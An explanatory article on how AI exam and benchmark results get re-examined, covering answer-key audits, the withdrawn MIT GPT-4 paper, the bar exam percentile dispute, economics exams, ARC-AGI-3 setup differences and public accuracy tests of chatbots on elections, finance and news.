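An audit that checks only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model gives the true answer to 30 of those 50 questions and matches the wrong key on the other 20. Correcting the whole key adds 30 correct answers and removes 20, so the model's accuracy rises by 1 percentage point. If the auditor checks only the answers marked wrong, it rises by 3 percentage points.

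The choice of models matters too. If an auditor checks only the questions one model was marked wrong on, that model can regain every point it unfairly lost, while its rivals gain only where they gave the same answers. Checking only questions where all the models gave the same answer avoids this favouritism, but such an audit can't be used to check a ranking. Correcting the 61 MMLU keys where the shared answer was right adds 1.1 percentage points to all 12 models' scores and cannot change their order.

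*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, used a better design. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys to 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models missed, and a random sample of 60 that all 12 got right. The researchers shuffled the questions and hid the models' answers. Claude worked out its own answer before judging each key, and a second review checked the keys it flagged.

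The 125 flags that stood covered 13% of the questions on which the leading models disagreed and at least 55% of those that every model missed. The published totals imply that at most 6 of the 60 solved questions were flagged. Of the 60 flags on questions where the leading models disagreed, 39 were for ambiguity, 15 for a second answer that was just as defensible, only 4 for a wrong key and 2 for an outdated one.

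Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and did not change the ranking, except to break one tie. The rise is weak evidence that the flags were right, because dropping questions that every model missed raises every score even if their keys are correct. The auditor was itself a language model and may share the other models' mistakes. The researchers have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

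To estimate the error rate of a whole key, an auditor also needs to check a random sample of the undisputed questions. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the key is wrong for 157 of the MMLU questions, as estimated, about 94 of those errors are among the 5,337 questions that the 12 models did not unanimously dispute. A random check of 300 of these questions would find about five errors, from which the Wilson formula would give a range of about 40 to 200 errors in the 5,337.

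## Exam claims that were re-examined

When a chatbot's exam result makes headlines, other people sometimes recheck the questions, answers and marks. Their reports can show how a claim fails, but they aren't a good guide to how often claims fail, because people tend to check the most surprising claims and those that hold up rarely get their own article. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose published claims at random and re-mark the exams behind them.

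Three of the four cases below concern GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the cases are outdated as evidence of what chatbots can do, but testers can still make the same mistakes.

### A perfect score at MIT

In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (June 2023), Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve every question in a test drawn from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science degrees. They collected 4,550 question parts from the problem sets and exams of 30 courses, then picked 288 at random from those that had a solution and no image.

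GPT-4 answered each question, then marked its own answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the official solution. If an answer got less than full marks, GPT-4 tried again with a different prompt. The table shows the share of questions solved after each stage.

| Stage | Solved so far |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| Adding the three most similar questions, with their answers | 93% |
| Adding instructions to reason step by step | 95% |
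| Having GPT-4 criticise and revise its answer | 97% |
| Having GPT-4 answer as various experts | 100% |

A question was not retried once an answer got full marks, so retries could only raise the score. Each retry also gave GPT-4 another chance to accept a wrong answer when grading, or to guess the right letter on the multiple-choice questions, which made up about 16% of the collection.

Some of the paper's other figures suggest lenient marking. In a separate run with one attempt per question, GPT-4 marked its own answers correct on 89% of the 147 parts that required an image as the answer, although the public version could write only text. It may have described some of the images or written code to draw them. It also scored itself at 91% on open-ended questions but only 81% on multiple choice, where lenient grading is harder.

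Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, saw the paper on 16 June as it spread on Twitter, and soon published a critique. According to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree*, they found 10 unsolvable questions. If all 10 were in the test, nobody should have scored above 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. A perfect score therefore meant that GPT-4 had seen answers or that the marking was wrong.

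They found that the solved examples in GPT-4's prompts had revealed some of the answers. The 4,550 parts came from only 1,679 questions, so the example most similar to a part being tested could easily be another part of the same question.

The students also had GPT-4 answer the test questions again, once each and without examples. They began marking the answers by hand, helped by volunteers with PhD-level expertise. Of the first 96, about 58% were right and 32% wrong. Each of the rest was either mostly right or answered an invalid question. The marking was unfinished, and nobody had double-checked it. But the standard error is about 5 points, far too small to explain the gap between 58% and the 90% that GPT-4 had given its own answers at the same stage. If the original answers were about as good as the new ones, and GPT-4 accepted all the right ones, it must also have accepted roughly 70%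 to 75% of the others.

On 24 June three of the paper's authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement about it, and the team withdrew the paper. The students' partial marking suggests that GPT-4 could solve more than half of these problems at the first attempt, which was impressive in 2023 but far from a perfect score.

### The top 10% on the bar exam

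When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer practical tasks.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average person. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. It scored 297 points in total, above the states' pass marks of 260 to 273.

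The "top 10%" figure is harder to trace. A footnote in Katz and colleagues' preprint mentions a score "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart available online. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that the exam's organisers publish no percentiles and that OpenAI gave no source for its claim. The best-known unofficial charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

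A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with four groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
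| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. On those assumptions, about 30% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 beats 62% of all first-timers. It therefore beats 32 of every 70 who pass, or about 46%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but its results section has the 45th, which fits the arithmetic better.)

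First-time test-takers are a reasonable comparison group for a claim about people who take the exam, though those who passed are better for a claim about lawyers. The February group is hard to defend for either claim. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers still reject Martínez's conclusion.

Martínez ran the multiple-choice part of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It scored 70.9% when asked simply to answer the question, and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

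The marks for the written answers are much less certain. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on each mark after comparing GPT-4's answers with sample answers that state bar associations had published as "good". They also showed some of the answers to colleagues, who gave marks at least as high. Katz and the other researchers acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official marking process.

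In that process, trained examiners follow detailed guidelines for each question. They first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to check that they apply the same standard. Katz's markers had no such guidelines or training, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Nobody knows what marks the "good" sample answers received, so matching them can't be converted into a particular mark. GPT-4 also had an advantage over human test takers because the researchers gave it each part of an essay question separately, after finding that this produced more detailed answers.

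Small errors in these marks have a large effect on the percentile. Martínez calculates that taking 9 points off the written half would lower GPT-4's percentile on that half from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time test takers. Katz and colleagues converted marks to points proportionally, so 9 points is about a quarter of a mark out of 6. The official process instead adjusts written marks to the spread of the multiple-choice scores, and this difference is another source of error.

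GPT-4 probably passed the bar exam. Its total would fall below the pass mark of 270 only if its written answers had been marked too high by an average of about 0.8 points out of 6. Martínez thinks an error large enough to reverse the result is very unlikely. But the strict and generous examiners in the Thai mock bar exam differed by about that much, so the pass is less certain than the 27-point margin makes it look.

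### Two economics exams

In 2023 two American economics professors tested GPT-4 on their own exams, each worth 90 points. It scored 74 on Bryan Caplan's exam, the highest score in the class, and 4 on Steven Landsburg's.

Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* includes all six questions with the answers and marks. The exam was for a new course, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen earlier versions of it. One question needs a short calculation. It supposes that fighting a pandemic lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year but saves 800,000 years of life, and asks how large the population must be before the cost exceeds the benefit. GPT-4 correctly answered 80 million. The other questions mostly ask for arguments from the course, including one from an essay by Caplan.

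Landsburg designed the nine questions in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) so that the standard method gives the wrong answer. In one, a monopoly sells apples and competing firms sell pears at the same price. A shopper who likes both equally wants to buy whichever is better for society. GPT-4 chose the pear on the grounds that monopolies are inefficient. The right answer is the apple, because a monopoly charges more than its product costs to make, so at equal prices the apple must have used fewer resources.

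The two professors also marked differently. Caplan gave most of the credit for a reasonable answer and deducted points for missing arguments. On his exam, 50 points out of 90 was enough for an A. Landsburg gave credit only for the main economic insight. On his exam, GPT-4 correctly calculated an amusement park's profit without a fence, but earned nothing for it because students should know how to do that before the course. It also concluded that cashews were not a Giffen good (one that people buy more of when its price rises). That appears to be right, given Landsburg's answer to a later question, but GPT-4 got zero because it gave no valid argument.

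Both answer keys are open to criticism. Caplan gave GPT-4 10 out of 15 on a question about whether a donor trying to do the most good should fund a universal basic income or an experiment with one. He took marks off partly because GPT-4 didn't say that the purpose of an experiment is to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader objected that this penalised GPT-4 for disagreeing with Caplan's politics.

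Landsburg asked how many of a town's 20 families would leave if its grocery stores merged into a monopoly. Landsburg's answer was 4, based on a monopoly price of $4 a pound. After readers pointed out that the price should be $7.50, Landsburg corrected the price but left the answer at 4. At $7.50, each family loses about $45 a month in consumer surplus, the value of its groceries beyond what it pays for them. Before the merger, no family was willing to pay more than $25 a month in rent, so by Landsburg's method all 20 would leave. GPT-4 still deserved to fail, because it gave no number and assumed that the monopoly would not raise its price.

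More generous marking would not have closed most of the gap. GPT-4 got all three of Landsburg's true-or-false statements wrong, and the median student scored about 75% on the exam, so the questions probably explain more of the difference than the marking does. The prompt also mattered. One reader got the right answer to the apple question twice in a row after telling GPT-4 to work step by step and consider only this purchase, but that is a substantial hint that the students didn't get.

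Fifteen questions from two courses are too few to show how much economics GPT-4 knew. Each professor marked only his own exam and knew that the answers came from GPT-4. To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the marking, both professors would need to mark both exams, with GPT-4's answers mixed in with students' answers and the names hidden.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

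Scores can also differ widely when nobody disputes the marking. ARC-AGI-3, run by ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out what its actions do and how to win, and its score depends partly on how few actions it needs. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two scores from ARC Prize for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

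The setups differ mainly in how much the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The table shows the earlier GPT-6 Astra's September scores at each level of reasoning effort.

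| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard setup and almost none in the adapted one. In the last row, reasoning was turned off, so there should have been little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. This suggests that keeping the private reasoning was not the only thing that helped, and better handling of the conversation history may explain much of that gain.

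OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% with it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that discarding the model's reasoning and cutting off old parts of the conversation kept it from learning as it played. OpenAI trains its models to keep both, and ChatGPT keeps them too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each with its setup.

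Both scores are valid. The standard score compares models that all have the same basic tools. The adapted score measures what the model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to use it. The adapted setup is also arguably closer to the conditions for the people who tried the games, since they could remember their earlier moves. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

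The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% without saying which setup produced it. This omission can change which model appears to be ahead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is about 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the same setup, but well below the 100% GPT-6.2 Astra scored on a different setup.

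## Tests of chatbots in public use

Most benchmarks put a fixed list of questions to a model, often with web search switched off. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups instead ask chatbots questions the public might ask, usually let them search the web, and have people compare the answers with reliable sources. These tests can catch errors that a benchmark misses, such as an answer based on an outdated web page. They are harder to mark, though, because a useful answer often needs exceptions and deadlines as well as the main fact, and the facts may change during the test.

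*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report of Full Fact's AI Trust Benchmark. Staff at the British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. The charity calls the results mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

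Ten weeks of daily answers to the same 22 questions are good evidence of how much a chatbot's answers vary, but little evidence of how it would do on other questions. If a chatbot were right 80% of the time, the choice of questions alone could give its score a standard error of up to 8.5 percentage points, however long the test ran.

A test of American election rules covered more questions but asked each one only once. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, used 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen of each 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and the other five contained a false or disputed claim. Six chatbots answered them in English and Spanish, giving 2,400 answers. The researchers had already written a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model compared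 the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible faults, then seven analysts decided the marks. Seeing the flags first may have made the analysts stricter, and less likely to notice faults that the model missed.

### What counts as an error

In English, 71% of the answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out information, such as a deadline, without which a voter could lose their chance to vote. About 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. The failure rate is therefore 29% if incomplete answers count as failures and 12% otherwise. Two of the inaccurate answers put Election Day on 4 November instead of 3 November.

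The headline that chatbots get 57% of financial answers wrong has a similar explanation. It comes from a report by Saturn, a British technology company that serves more than 750 financial advice firms. These firms arguably compete with chatbots, so Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time.

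A rule like this can fail a chatbot that gets most items right. If an answer needs eight items and a chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it passes 0.9^8 = 43% of the time. Saturn's models passed only 54% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. This suggests the marking rule accounts for much of the 57%.

Omissions made up at least 55% of the failures. Invented rules made up 6% and out-of-date guidance 2%, which together come to about 5% of all answers. Randall doesn't say what was wrong in the remaining failures. If each failure has only one category, between 5% and 25% of all answers contained something false or outdated.

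The best-known test of chatbots' answers about the news also counted different faults together. In this study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries each put a set of 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, including poor sourcing, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) treats the 45% as the share of the time that the assistants misrepresent the news. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

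| Subject of the test | Answers with any fault that counted | Answers with false or outdated information |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, in English | 29% | 12% |
| Elections, in Spanish | 45% | 18% |
| Personal finance | 57% | 5% to 25% |
| News | 45% | 20% (major problems only) |

The first column may not be exaggerated, since an answer that omits the deadline can do as much harm as one that gives the wrong deadline. But "wrong" is a misleading label for that column. De la Fuente and colleagues based their category on whether a voter who followed the answer could run into trouble. That test is easier to interpret than a list of required items, some of which a particular customer may not need.

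### Whether the questions lean towards failure

The mix of questions can affect a chatbot's reported accuracy as much as the definition of an error does. Saturn's models passed 12% of the hardest questions and 54% of the easiest, so a different mix could have produced any average between the two. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn that their results are not an estimate of performance across the country. Even among these ten states, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio.

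Results also depend on how directly a question is asked. Utah requires people who vote by mail to fill in a four-digit identification field, but in 2026 it still counts a ballot without the digits if the signature matches. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. A voter who doesn't know about the rule can't ask about it directly, so the broader questions are probably the better test.

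Results on false claims differ even more. The six election chatbots rejected 91% of the false or disputed claims in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the news study that found lower scores without answer options, reports that four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions about that day's BBC news. When the researchers changed one detail so that the question assumed something false, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

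The likely reason is that journalists have already debunked the famous claims about elections and a chatbot can find their articles, while nobody had debunked a detail that the researchers had just invented. People misremember details, but probably not in every question they ask. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* treats the low scores, based on 100 questions per model, as a stress test rather than a measure of everyday use.

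Some tests deliberately use questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on those images and claims. Such tests can find weaknesses, but they can't give an overall error rate. The consumer organisation Which? came closer to everyday use in September 2025, when it asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, although someone still had to decide which questions counted as common.

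A tester could check whether a list of questions is representative by drawing others at random from conversations that users have agreed to share, then marking the answers under the same rules. If chatbots did much better on those, the original list was unusually hard. Another check is to have people answer the original questions. The Stanford team didn't do this because testing people and chatbots on the same day's news was too difficult. Without such a comparison, a reader can't tell whether a 29% failure rate is worse than a voter would get from a search engine or a busy election office.

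Publishing the questions before any chatbot answers them would stop a tester from dropping the ones that chatbots get right, but the tester could still choose difficult topics.

### Asking the same question again

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. If it is right with probability p each time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of k right answers in a row is p^k. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time gives 100 right answers in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. One that is right 97% of the time has more than a 50% chance of making a mistake in its first 23 answers. Small error rates matter most when a program uses a chatbot for a long series of steps and one error spoils the result.

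A chatbot's mistakes are often not independent. Two chatbots could both be 99% accurate, one because it gets a random 1% of answers wrong and the other because it always fails the same 1% of questions. A person who got a wrong answer and asked again would almost certainly get a correct one from the first chatbot, but the second would fail again. Their accuracy scores are the same, so a tester has to repeat each question to tell them apart.

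Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a chatbot can repeat the same mistake every day. Over a ten-week test like Full Fact's, a changed answer may be right because the facts have changed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability on easy questions. Google DeepMind released this benchmark on 24 November 2026. It tests models, not public products, and doesn't allow web search. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

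A model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, so 16 answers have to be right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the researchers asked each question six times, which lets them estimate the chance that four attempts would all be right. By the usual formula, if a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, that estimated chance is one in three.

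OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, although it answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With 136 families, the 95% margin of error for Astra's score is up to about 4.5 points either way.

If Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families (0.978^16). Its actual score was much higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about how reliably chatbots answer written questions.

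People found the questions fairly easy. Faisal reports that human raters were right 90.8% of the time on one attempt, less often than the best models. This probably overstates human accuracy, because an original question stayed in the test only if at least three of four raters got it right. The figure also can't be compared with 92.4%, which requires 16 right answers. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time.

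The questions are also skewed towards ones that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is looser than it sounds, because even if all five models were right 99% of the time, a question would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so the filter may have kept fewer of the questions that OpenAI's models find hard. Future versions could be more skewed. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

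### Why benchmark scores often look better

Public tests don't always produce lower scores than benchmarks. GPT-5.5 got 81% on MMLU-Pro in Choi and colleagues' grading experiment, but 89% of its English answers about elections were accurate and complete. The MMLU-Pro questions are harder. Comparing two tests can't show why their scores differ, but some studies changed one thing at a time or scored the same answers in two ways.

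| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| News questions without answer options | 87% | 70% to 71% |
| News questions with a false detail | 88% to 96% | 19% to 70% |
| Election answers in English, counting omissions as failures | 88% | 71% |
| Complete and accurate election answers, Spanish instead of English | 71% | 55% |
| Financial answers from free instead of paid models | 51% | 37% |
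| Astra on easy questions, requiring every answer to be right | 97.8% | 92.4% |

These differences can't be added together, because they were measured on different chatbots and questions. But several often apply at the same time. Developers' best-known scores usually come from their strongest models, answering well-formed questions in English, with one point for the main answer. A person using a free chatbot in Spanish may ask a muddled question and need every detail of the reply to be correct.

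Web search can also cause errors. Stanford HAI traced 39% of the wrong answers to the ordinary news questions to a failure to find relevant material, and 33% to the use of a related source with different facts. Accuracy was 79% for questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five regional services. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. In the election test, chatbots could search but sometimes gave no sources, and only a third of the answers without sources were complete.

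Some of these errors may be in the answer key. One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The grader marked it wrong because it disagreed with the BBC, but that doesn't establish which figure is right. About 4% of all the answers in the study were based on a different source, so they could matter when two chatbots are only a few points apart.

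Even these tests don't fully reproduce what the public sees. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six chatbots through a service for programmers, which may lack the election safeguards in the companies' own apps. Companies also change their products without warning. During the research for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing some written answers with lists of links, so the later replies needed different grading from the earlier ones.
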